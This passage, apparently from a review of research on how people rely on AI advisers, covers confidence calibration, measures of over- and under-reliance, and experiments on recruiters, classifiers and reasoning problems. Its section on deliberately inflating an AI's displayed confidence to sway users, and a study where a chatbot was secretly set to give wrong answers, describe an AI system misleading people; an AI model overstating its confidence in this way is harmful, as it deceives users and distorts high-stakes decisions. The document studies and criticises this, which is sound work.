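Changing the displayed confidence by ten points changed how often people adopted the advice by 13 to 17 points. Overconfidence led them to accept more wrong advice, underconfidence led them to reject more right advice, and the two did about equal damage. This is a problem for Warren and colleagues' suggestion that developers should err on the side of low confidence because people's trust falls further after a confident error. Understating confidence may protect the adviser's reputation, but users lose the benefit of good advice.

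It isn't surprising that so few people noticed. By the formula in the previous section, a user would need to know the outcomes of about 137 answers to detect that an adviser stating 80% confidence is right only 70% of the time. Participants in the first experiment saw ten answers and learned none of the outcomes. Users of a real adviser will often be in a similar position, so the developer has to find the miscalibration.

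Telling people that the adviser was miscalibrated didn't solve the problem either. Most now recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy improved no more than before. With the overconfident adviser, the measured rate of following wrong advice fell from 41% to 32%, but the rate of ignoring right advice rose from 73% to 80%. People warned about the underconfident adviser had reason to follow its advice more, but they trusted its answers less than people who weren't warned, even though it was just as accurate. They seem to have taken the warning to mean that the adviser was less competent.

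The wording of the warnings may have contributed. The warning about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that shows 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Stating the real figures might have worked better. Correcting the displayed number would be simpler, because users wouldn't have to adjust it themselves.

### The case for exaggerating confidence

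People often ignore advice that is better than their own judgement, so an adviser that overstates its confidence might help them. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this idea on four tasks, each with two possible answers. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person had a high income. They marked their answer on a sliding scale from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other. Then they saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could adjust their answer.

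The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated and about 80% accurate. People knew its overall accuracy, but in the first round they still adjusted their response only about half the time. The researchers used these data to train a model that predicts whether a person will respond to a piece of advice and, if so, how far they will move. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. The change has two adjustable numbers, α and β:

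displayed log-odds = α × calibrated log-odds + β

This adjustment never changes the recommended answer. When β is zero, it is temperature scaling, with α equal to 1/T. A positive β raises every confidence level, the lowest ones most. With α = 1 and β = 0.54, for example, 55% becomes 68%, 70% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 94%.

In a new round, Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly showed participants either the original or the exaggerated confidence. According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), exaggeration improved final accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. British participants, whose data had not been used to choose the change, improved by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities. The proposed explanation is that people tended to ignore advice with 60% or 70% confidence, even when their own answers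 were less reliable than that.

The advisers in the two studies had very different advantages over their users, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that overconfidence did harm. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people alone had been right 64% of the time. If their errors were independent, the adviser would be right and the user wrong in about 32% of cases, and the reverse would be true in about 6%. Persuading users to accept more of the advice, whether or not it was right, would therefore correct about five errors for each one it caused.

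In the photograph study, the adviser was right 70% of the time and users were right 65% of the time. By the same calculation, indiscriminate persuasion would correct an error in about 25% of cases and cause one in about 20%. Users would do much better by choosing carefully which advice to accept, and exaggerated confidence makes that harder. So exaggeration is most likely to improve accuracy when the adviser is much better than its users, which is also when users are least able to catch its mistakes.

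### Objections to exaggeration

The most obvious objection to inflating the displayed confidence is that it deceives people. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and say they aren't proposing it for practical use. Zou argues in the Stanford HAI article that some errors are inevitable, since even a perfectly calibrated adviser can't prevent mistakes if people ignore it. That is true, but the displayed number is still misleading, and a patient or client who learned that the developer had deliberately inflated it would have good reason to object.

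In high-stakes decisions, the probability often matters as well as the recommended answer. Suppose a treatment is worth its side effects only if the diagnosis is at least 75% likely to be right. If the adviser shows 80% when the true figure is 70%, the doctor will give a treatment that does more harm than good on average, even though the diagnosis is the most likely one. The experiments measured whether people chose the right one of two answers, so they would not have detected this kind of harm.

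Users may also learn to discount the exaggeration. The participants received no feedback on individual questions and took part only briefly, so they had little chance to discover that "80%" meant 70%. Professionals who used the adviser for months might discover it, and would then have reason to doubt all its confidence levels, including accurate ones. The developer could then keep the original effect only by exaggerating more. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated users as unchanging and didn't test experts.

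Li and colleagues also worry that a developer could choose the exaggeration to serve its own interests. A company that earns a commission on investments could use the same method to find the confidence levels that sell the most investments. An outside auditor can check whether an adviser's confidence matches its accuracy, but would find it much harder to check whether a deliberate mismatch was well intentioned.

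If users overrate themselves and so neglect advice that is 70% likely to be right, the developer can show them how often people like them are right on similar cases. This is an honest alternative to exaggerating the adviser's confidence. The participants in the experiments knew the adviser's accuracy but not their own, so the results don't show whether it would have worked as well.

### Why the adviser's confidence must fit with the user's own

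Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be hard to use if it doesn't fit with what the user already believes. Suppose an adviser gives each of 200 patients a 60% chance of having a disease, and 120 of them have it. Half of the patients have a symptom that alarms doctors but is a sign that the disease is less likely, and the adviser ignores it. The disease is present in 45 of the 100 patients with the symptom and 75 of the 100 without it.

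The adviser is calibrated, since 60% of the patients have the disease. But a doctor who diagnoses the disease only in patients with the alarming symptom will be right about 45 patients with the symptom and 25 without it, or 35% overall. Following the adviser every time would give the correct diagnosis for 60%. Diagnosing the disease only in patients without the symptom would be best, at 65%, but no doctor would think of doing that without seeing the outcomes.

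Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call the missing property alignment. It requires an event to be at least as likely when the adviser and the user are both more confident that it will happen. They measure the worst violation:

alignment error = max [P(event | a, h) − P(event | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are two levels of the adviser's confidence in the event, and h and h′ are two levels of the user's. In the example, the adviser's confidence is the same for all patients, but the disease is 30 percentage points more likely when the doctor is less confident, so the alignment error is 0.30. The researchers had earlier proved that such errors limit how well people can do if they reasonably put more trust in more confident predictions.

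One experiment tested whether alignment matters in practice, using a card game with an adviser that was perfectly calibrated by design. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The participant then saw the adviser's probability that the card was red and could revise the guess. For each probability the adviser gave, half of the piles contained somewhat more red cards than it implied and half contained correspondingly fewer.

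The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which 21 cards people saw. One group saw a fair sample. In the misaligned group, the sample usually contained too few red cards when the pile had more red than the adviser implied, and too many when the pile had less. So among piles with the same advice, samples with more red tended to come from piles with less, like the misleading symptom in the medical example. A third group saw samples with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the real differences between piles. The alignment error was 0.20 in the misaligned group, 0.06 with fair samples and 0.10 in the third group.

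When participants first guessed the less common colour in the pile, seeing the advice led those in the two better-aligned groups to switch to the more common colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the misaligned group. Poor calibration can't explain this gap, because the misaligned group had the lowest measured expected calibration error, at 0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090 in the others.

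The reason for the difference is less clear. The researchers calculated that the best result sensible players could have achieved was almost the same in every group, so the limit in their theorem can't explain most of the difference. A more direct explanation is that the adviser disagreed with participants less often in the misaligned group. The biased samples pulled participants' guesses towards the adviser's view, so when participants were wrong, the adviser was more likely to agree with them and had less chance to correct them.

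The developer can improve alignment by multicalibrating the adviser across groups defined by the user's own confidence. In the medical example, the adviser would then show 45% when the doctor is alarmed and 75% when the doctor isn't. A doctor who followed the new numbers would be right 65% of the time. In the card game, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used data from 302 extra participants to multicalibrate the adviser for a fourth group, which saw the same biased samples as the misaligned group. The alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12.

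Participants chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often, and the evidence was strong only for rounds when their first guess was already the better one. More data might allow a finer adjustment. An adviser for doctors would also need records of how confident the doctors were before seeing its advice, together with the eventual diagnoses, and few hospitals are likely to have these.

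An adviser's confidence affects the user's. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed. The effect continued after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. An adviser that adjusts to the user's confidence should therefore ask for it before showing its own. Even then, the user's answer may partly reflect how confident the adviser sounded on earlier cases.

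## Telling over-reliance from sensible trust

Counting every wrong answer a user accepts as over-reliance is most misleading when the adviser is more accurate than the user. A user who rejects advice at random will accept fewer wrong answers but make more mistakes overall.

### Why accepting wrong advice can be sensible

Suppose an adviser and a user each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The adviser is right 90% of the time and the user 70%, and their errors are independent.

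| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 630 | 270 |
| Adviser wrong | 70 | 30 |

The user and the adviser disagree on 340 of the 1,000 questions, and the adviser is right on 270 of those (79%). A user who always follows the adviser accepts all 100 of its wrong answers and scores 90%. A more sceptical user, who overrides the adviser in a random half of the disagreements, rejects 35 wrong answers but also 135 right ones, and scores 80%. The sceptic makes twice as many mistakes overall, despite accepting only 65 of the adviser's wrong answers.

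This doesn't depend much on the errors being independent. If the adviser and the user never missed the same question, the adviser would be right in 75% of their disagreements, the lowest share possible with these accuracies. If the user missed every question the adviser missed, the adviser would be right in every disagreement.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the adviser was more likely to be right than the user. In its example, two loan applications have identical details and the adviser predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite having no way to tell the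 applications apart.

Grading by outcome can also lead to contradictory conclusions. Guo and colleagues point out that when people with an adviser do better than people alone but worse than the adviser alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count accepted errors in such experiments often conclude that people relied on it too much. The sceptic above accepted 65 of the adviser's 100 errors but would gain ten points by always following it, and so fits both descriptions.

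### When the user should stand firm

A user who always follows this adviser can't score more than 90%. To do better, the user has to know in which disagreements the adviser is likely to be wrong, and calibrated confidence makes this possible.

Suppose the adviser answers "yes" with 55% confidence, while the user is 70% sure that the answer is "no" and has good reason to be. If their evidence is independent and both answers were equally likely at the start, then:

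odds that the adviser is right = (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 0.52

That gives the adviser a 34% probability of being right, so the user should keep their own answer. If the adviser had stated 90% confidence, the odds would have been 3.9 to 1, a probability of 79%, and the user should have switched to the adviser's answer. Under these assumptions, the user should follow the adviser whenever it is the more confident of the two.

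Now suppose the adviser states 95% confidence in 875 of its 1,000 answers and 55% in the other 125, and is right at those rates. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, and the user is still right 70% of the time on both kinds of question. A user who follows the adviser when it states 95% and ignores it when it states 55% gets about 919 answers right, compared with 900 for the adviser alone and 700 for the user alone. The gain over the adviser alone is small because the adviser seldom states low confidence.

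Even this user accepts all 44 errors that the adviser makes with 95% confidence. That isn't over-reliance, because the user has no information that distinguishes these errors from the 831 right answers given with the same confidence.

The user's own confidence has to be justified too. Someone who is right 70% of the time but always feels 95% sure would override the adviser even when it stated 90% confidence, and would be wrong in 79% of those disagreements.

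When an adviser doesn't show its confidence, users can draw on other information to decide when to rely on it. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Similarly, a user who knows that an adviser rarely raises false alarms can accept its alarms and spend more time checking the cases it passes as normal.

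### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all answers

The rate at which users agree with the adviser includes cases in which they would have given the same answer anyway. In the example above, a user who ignored the adviser would still agree with it 66% of the time.

The switch fraction avoids this problem if it covers only the cases in which the user's first answer differed from the advice:

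switch fraction = switches to the adviser's answer / initial disagreements

How often people switch to an AI's advice doesn't show whether the switches were improvements. The weight of advice, which measures how far people move a numerical estimate towards the advice, has the same weakness. It is also of little use for yes-or-no answers, which can't move part of the way.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that take correctness into account:

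relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

They treat 100% on both as the ideal, but a user can reach it only by knowing exactly when the adviser is wrong. Even then, the final answers may be poor. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can perfectly check the advice of an image classifier that is right only 10% of the time. Both follow the advice when it is right and classify the remaining images themselves. One ends up with 82% accuracy and the other with 55%, because the first is better at classifying those remaining images.

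Another approach measures automation bias directly. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a paper on AI in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), describes a proposal to count "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overrides a right first judgement. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, compare the odds of this happening with the odds that the user resists:

automation bias = [a / (N − a)] / [b / (N − b)]

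Here a is the number of right first answers that the user abandoned for wrong advice, b is the number that the user kept despite wrong advice, and N is the total number of cases. Conservatism bias, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias, uses the same formula, but a is the number of wrong first answers that the user kept despite right advice, and b is the number that the user corrected.

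*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) interprets an automation bias above 1 as a sign that the AI encourages people to accept its errors. A conservatism bias above 1 means that users kept their wrong answers more often than they accepted the right advice. This bias was 6.29 with the mismatched confidence labels that Fregosi and colleagues tested, and 6.94 for clinicians reading MRI scans in one study by Campagner and colleagues.

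The table gives these measures for four users of the adviser that is right 90% of the time. The last user follows its advice when its stated confidence is 95% but not when it is 55%.

| User | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 70% | 66% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | ∞ |
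| Overrides a random half | 80% | 83% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Always follows | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | ∞ | 0 |
| Uses the confidence | 92% | 94% | 82% | 92% | 56% | 0.77 | 0.06 |

The user who overrides the advice in a random half of the disagreements appears to have neither bias, yet is ten points less accurate than the user who always follows it, whose automation bias is infinite. The user who makes the best use of the confidence still gives up 44% of their right answers when the advice is wrong. None of these measures shows how much over-reliance or under-reliance the user could have avoided with the information they had.

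### The same behaviour under different names

Researchers haven't settled on how to measure reliance on AI. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten reported relative AI reliance, and eight reported the switch fraction. Thirteen had a separate measure of over-reliance but only eight had one of under-reliance, so this literature is better suited to detecting too much trust in AI than too little.

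Researchers also use conflicting terms. When a user switches from a wrong answer to the adviser's right one, some call it "appropriate reliance", others "correct AI reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance".

Studies that use the same term may also divide by different totals. The user who overrides the adviser in a random half of the disagreements abandons 35 right answers for wrong advice. Those 35 are 10% of all disagreements, which is how Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in their appendix, but 50% of the cases in which the user was right and the adviser wrong. If the 30 errors that both made independently are included, the user's final answer matches 65% of the adviser's wrong answers. A reader comparing over-reliance rates from two papers therefore has to check both formulas. The review also inverts the formula for weight of advice, so a user who moved a quarter of the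 way towards the advice would score 4 instead of 0.25.

### Comparison with an ideal user

Guo and colleagues compare real users with an ideal user who sees the same question, the real user's first answer and the advice. The ideal user knows how likely each answer is to be right given this information, and picks the one more likely to be right. In the example, the ideal user follows the adviser only when it states 95% confidence and scores 91.9%, which is the benchmark. The baseline is the higher of the scores that the adviser and the user get alone, here 90%.

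A real user can fall short of the benchmark by following the adviser too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. To separate these failings, Guo and colleagues calculate a restricted benchmark, which is the best possible score for someone who follows the adviser in the same share of disagreements as the real user. Then:

reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

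discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − user's score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Here are the losses for three users in percentage points, before the division.

| User | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 90.0% | 1.9 | 0 |
| Follows in a random 82% of disagreements | 86.5% | 0 | 5.4 |
| Follows in a random 50% of disagreements | 80.0% | 8.6 | 3.3 |

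The ideal user follows the adviser in 82% of disagreements. A user who always follows it therefore over-relies by this definition, but loses only 1.9 points. A user who follows it just as often as the ideal user, but in randomly chosen cases, does worse. When the adviser is much better than the user, overriding it in the wrong cases can therefore do more harm than never overriding it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this barely reduced their performance. Most of their shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so explanations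 that only lowered trust in the AI would have helped little.

The exact size of that loss is uncertain. Each question had its own text, so Guo and colleagues couldn't measure how often the AI was right on identical questions. Their main calculation in effect gave the ideal user each question's answer in hindsight, which overstates discrimination loss. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped, which tends to understate the benchmark, and reached the same conclusions.

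In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal user could hardly improve on it. An experiment like that can test whether people accept good advice, but is poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together than either alone. The formulas for both losses also divide by the gap between benchmark and baseline. A small gap therefore inflates the losses, so researchers should report them in points as well.

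Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance ignores whether users reject wrong advice. This is a fair criticism of one part of the method, the share of disagreements in which people follow the adviser. But it doesn't apply to the method as a whole, because discrimination loss penalises users for misjudging which advice to reject.

The method covers only choices between the user's answer and the adviser's. Numerical estimates allow a similar comparison, because the best weight of advice has a simple formula when the two errors are independent and neither side tends to guess too high or too low:

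best weight = user's error variance / (user's error variance + adviser's error variance)

Suppose a user estimates the distance between cities with a standard error of 60 km, and the adviser does so with a standard error of 20 km. The best weight to give the advice is 3,600 / (3,600 + 400) = 0.9, which reduces the user's error to 19 km. A user who gives it a weight of 0.25 has an error of 45 km and is relying on the advice far too little.

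### What participants need to know

Comparing participants with an ideal user is fair only if the participants had the information needed to find the best response. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that most experiments don't provide it. They examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and seven did so in every condition.

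One of their examples is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. A model that is 80% accurate predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants lose 50 cents for every delayed flight they book and every punctual one they turn down. The experimenters don't tell participants how often flights are delayed.

Suppose the model gives a warning for 80% of delayed flights and 20% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, 80% of its warnings are right, and participants should heed them. If only one flight in ten is delayed, 1,000 flights produce 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones. Only 31% of the warnings are right, so participants should book anyway. The model is 80% accurate in both cases. If participants don't know the rate of delays, they can't know whether to follow a warning, and the experimenters can't fairly call them over-reliant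 for following one.

Participants also need to know what each kind of mistake costs. When both mistakes cost the same, they should turn down a flight if the chance of delay is above 50%. Hullman and colleagues describe another payment scheme in which booking a delayed flight is the most expensive mistake, and the threshold falls to about 36%. Participants should therefore turn down a flight with a 40% chance of delay only under the second scheme. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers evaluated decisions by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants.

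In a sound experiment, researchers tell participants what they can choose, what outcomes are possible and how their decisions will be scored. They also tell them how common each outcome is and how reliable the adviser is, or give them a calibrated probability for each case. Practice cases with the answers shown can provide some of this information. The stated accuracy has to match the adviser's accuracy on the cases participants see. Some studies quoted a model's accuracy on a large test set, then showed a selection of cases on which it was more or less accurate. Researchers should also compare participants' scores with the best attainable score, which is usually below 100%.

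Participants can also learn when to trust the adviser if they are told the right answer after each case, but few experiments provide this outcome feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of 74 studies had any condition with outcome feedback, and that the median number of trials was 30. An adviser that is right 90% of the time makes only about three errors in 30 cases, so even with feedback participants would learn little about where it fails.

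Experiments that leave out this information can still be useful. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised trial can show that an adviser improves accuracy, even if participants knew little about it. Users outside the laboratory often don't know how reliable an adviser is either, so developers have good reason to study what people do without that knowledge. But if users follow bad advice because nobody told them how often the adviser is wrong, the developer should tell them before concluding that they trust AI too much.

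## What users do when the adviser is good but sometimes wrong

A user who knows how often the adviser is wrong still has to decide how much to check its answers. If each check takes five minutes, finding one error takes 50 minutes on average when the adviser is right 90% of the time, and more than eight hours when it is right 99% of the time. Users can therefore reasonably check less as the adviser improves, but they may cut back so much that their decisions get worse.

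Leaving aside right advice that the user rejects, the errors that reach the final decision are:

final errors = adviser's error rate × share of its errors that the user misses

A large improvement in an adviser's accuracy is hard for users to cancel out by catching fewer of its errors. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and the user catches half of its errors, 5 decisions in 100 are wrong. If the adviser is right 99% of the time and the user catches none of its errors, only 1 is wrong. After a smaller improvement, users can end up making more mistakes than before. A user who catches half the errors of an adviser that is right 75% of the time makes 12.5 mistakes per 100 decisions. If the adviser improves to 85% and the user then catches only a tenth of its errors, the user makes 13.5.

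### A model of when users check

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models this trade-off for a recruiter deciding whether an applicant is good enough to interview. The adviser gives each applicant a signal s between 0 and 1. Its precision, a, determines how the signals are distributed:

good applicants: f(s) = a × s^(a−1)

poor applicants: f(s) = a × (1 − s)^(a−1)

When a is 1, both formulas equal 1, so the signal contains no information. As a rises, good applicants' signals cluster near 1 and poor applicants' near 0. If half of all applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular applicant is good:

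P(good | s) = s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

When a is 2, this simplifies to s, so a signal of 0.7 means a 70% chance.

The recruiter earns 1 for a right decision and can pay a cost, C, to check the application, which always reveals the truth. Checking therefore earns 1 − C, while following the advice earns, on average, the probability that it is right. If C is 0.2, the recruiter checks whenever the advice is less than 80% likely to be right. When a is 2, that means checking every signal between 0.2 and 0.8, or 60% of applications. The recruiter follows the advice on the other 40%, which leads to wrong decisions on 4% of all applications, so final accuracy is 96%.

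The table repeats this calculation for four advisers.

| Precision (a) | Adviser alone | Cases checked | Adviser's errors caught | Final accuracy | Payoff after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 84% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 76% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 61% | 98.8% | 0.98 |

As the adviser becomes more accurate, final accuracy falls and then recovers. It is lowest, at about 95.6%, when the adviser alone is right about 80% of the time. With no adviser, the recruiter would check every application and never make a mistake.

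But the recruiter's payoff, after subtracting effort, keeps rising as the adviser improves, from 0.80 with no adviser to 0.98 with the best one. The recruiter accepts a few more errors in exchange for much less work, which is sensible if the recruiter bears the consequences of both. An employer or patient who suffers from the mistakes but doesn't do the checking may want more checking than the user does.

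The dip in accuracy also depends on checks being perfect. Suppose instead a check finds the truth nine times in ten and costs 0.1, so the recruiter still checks whenever the advice is less than 80% likely to be right. Final accuracy is then 90% with no adviser and 89.6%, 90.0%, 91.8% and 98.2% with the four advisers, so the dip almost disappears. Dell'Acqua expects a J-shaped curve like this, instead of a U-shaped one, when checks are imperfect.

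The model therefore fits some advisers better than others. A programmer who can run a thorough test, or a doctor who can order a biopsy, can check advice almost perfectly. The ear clinicians had only their own reading of the image, which was less accurate than the AI's. When users' only check is their own judgement, and it is worse than the adviser's, they lose much less by checking less.

Dell'Acqua also proves that, in this model, underestimating the adviser never makes decisions less accurate. For example, suppose a recruiter believes the adviser is 75% accurate when it is actually 82% accurate. The recruiter checks 55% of applications instead of 39%, and final accuracy rises from 95.7% to 98.2%. The recruiter's payoff falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87, because the gain in accuracy isn't quite worth the extra effort. The model leaves out users who overrate their own judgement and override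 an adviser that is better than they are, and the experiment suggests that this omission matters a great deal.

### Recruiters with better and worse advisers

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform to select applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an OECD survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so each one had a right answer. One group of recruiters had an AI with perfect predictions, one had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, and one had no AI. The instructions included the AI's accuracy.

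Each recruiter judged 44 applications: four alone, eight with the AI, and then 32 that counted towards the results. They learned the right answers only during the first twelve. They could earn up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly wage. The figures below adjust for differences between the recruiters in each group and leave out 19 who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Time per application | Decisions that followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy |
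|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | – | 72% |
| 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Perfect | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, but they didn't click on significantly more of the information in the application.

The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The two groups differed by about one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The group with the weaker AI did better on this measure, but the result was borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). Of the two groups, only the one with the weaker AI was significantly more accurate than recruiters without AI.

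Neither group did meaningfully better than its AI, and the group with the 85% AI would have gained about 11 points by following it every time. A meta-analysis in the next section finds that this is common when the AI is more accurate than the user.

The published averages also show where that group lost accuracy. The recruiters disagreed with the AI on about 26 of every 100 applications, and because each decision was yes or no, exactly one of them was right each time. Since the AI was 85% accurate and the recruiters 74%, the recruiters must have corrected about 8 of the AI's 15 errors and rejected about 18 of its correct recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overrode it, always wrongly, on about 15% of applications.

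By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the weaker AI would have caught about 24 of its 25 errors while rejecting 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who were right only 72% of the time without help are unlikely to have spotted nearly every error, so the 53% figure may be too low.

Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters. With the weaker AI, they gained 3.1 points over similar recruiters who had no AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and less experienced recruiters gained 16.8. We would expect this pattern if experienced people rely more on their own judgement, but the gains from the weaker AI are too small and uncertain to show that the two groups differ.

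The experiment is good evidence that people spend less time on each case when they believe the adviser is better, but it gives little support for making an adviser worse to keep its users attentive.

### Three image classifiers

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, also varied the adviser's accuracy. They had 135 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and clock. Each person classified 192 photographs, first alone and then with advice from one of three image classifiers. One classifier was clearly worse than people, one was about as good and one was better. Participants learned the right answer after every photograph.

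About half the participants saw only the classifier's top answer. The others saw the possible categories shaded in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. With all three classifiers, people were more accurate on average after seeing the advice, even when the classifier was less accurate than they were.

Showing confidence helped people who had the best classifier and hurt people who had the worst. With the best classifier, it raised the odds of a right final answer by 14%, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to 82%. People also changed their answers less often, particularly when they had been sure of their first answer. With the worst classifier, it lowered the odds by 23%, which would lower an accuracy of 80% to about 75%, and people changed their answers more often.

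Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who can't see an adviser's confidence rely on its overall accuracy instead, and so follow a good adviser even on cases where they have reason to trust themselves more. This would explain some over-reliance on good advisers without assuming that people stop paying attention. The least accurate classifier in the experiment was also the worst calibrated, so its displayed confidence may have misled people. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration.

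These effects are less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Each group had only 20 to 24 people, and the analysis doesn't appear to account for each person making 192 decisions. The confidence display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which alone may have changed some answers.

### Watching for rare failures

Psychologists studied the same problem in aircraft automation decades earlier. In a 1993 flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 82%.

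This result comes from comparing steady with changing reliability, so it doesn't show that people watch a system less closely because it is more reliable. When participants' only task was to watch for malfunctions, they caught most of the failures whether reliability was steady or changing. Someone who reviews an adviser's output between other tasks is therefore likely to miss more than someone whose only job is to review it.

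People also easily miss rare errors when they are looking for them. In an experiment that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A user who checks the answers of an adviser with 99% accuracy has a similar task, because only 1% of the answers are wrong.

By the formula at the start of this section, though, a user who misses 30% of the errors of an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time is left with 3 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, while a user who misses 7% of the errors of an adviser that is wrong half the time is left with 35. The user of the better adviser ends up with far fewer errors despite catching a smaller share of them. The lower count would matter less if the remaining errors were much more harmful, such as missed cancers.

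### Wrong answers to reasoning problems

A good adviser makes too few errors to study in a short experiment. A researcher would need almost 7,000 decisions to observe 200 errors by an adviser that is right 97% of the time. Many researchers therefore plant errors in the advice.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half of the problems and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time.

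In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the problems, while those with access solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% among people with access and 65% among those without.

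The 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people, because it includes those who would have made the same tempting mistake by themselves. The fall from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, since it compares randomly assigned groups on the same problems.

Access to the chatbot even helped slightly overall. The average of 71% and 31.5% is about 51%, five points better than people did without it, although half of its answers were wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to:

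0.9 × 71% + 0.1 × 31.5% ≈ 67%

On the same assumption, access to the chatbot would be harmful only if it was right less than about 36% of the time. However, people's confidence rose by 12 points, more than twice as much as their accuracy did.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per problem. The time limit lowered their accuracy whether the chatbot was right or wrong, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling right advice from wrong.

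In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each problem whether they had been right. Everyone answered one problem, chosen at random, without the chatbot.

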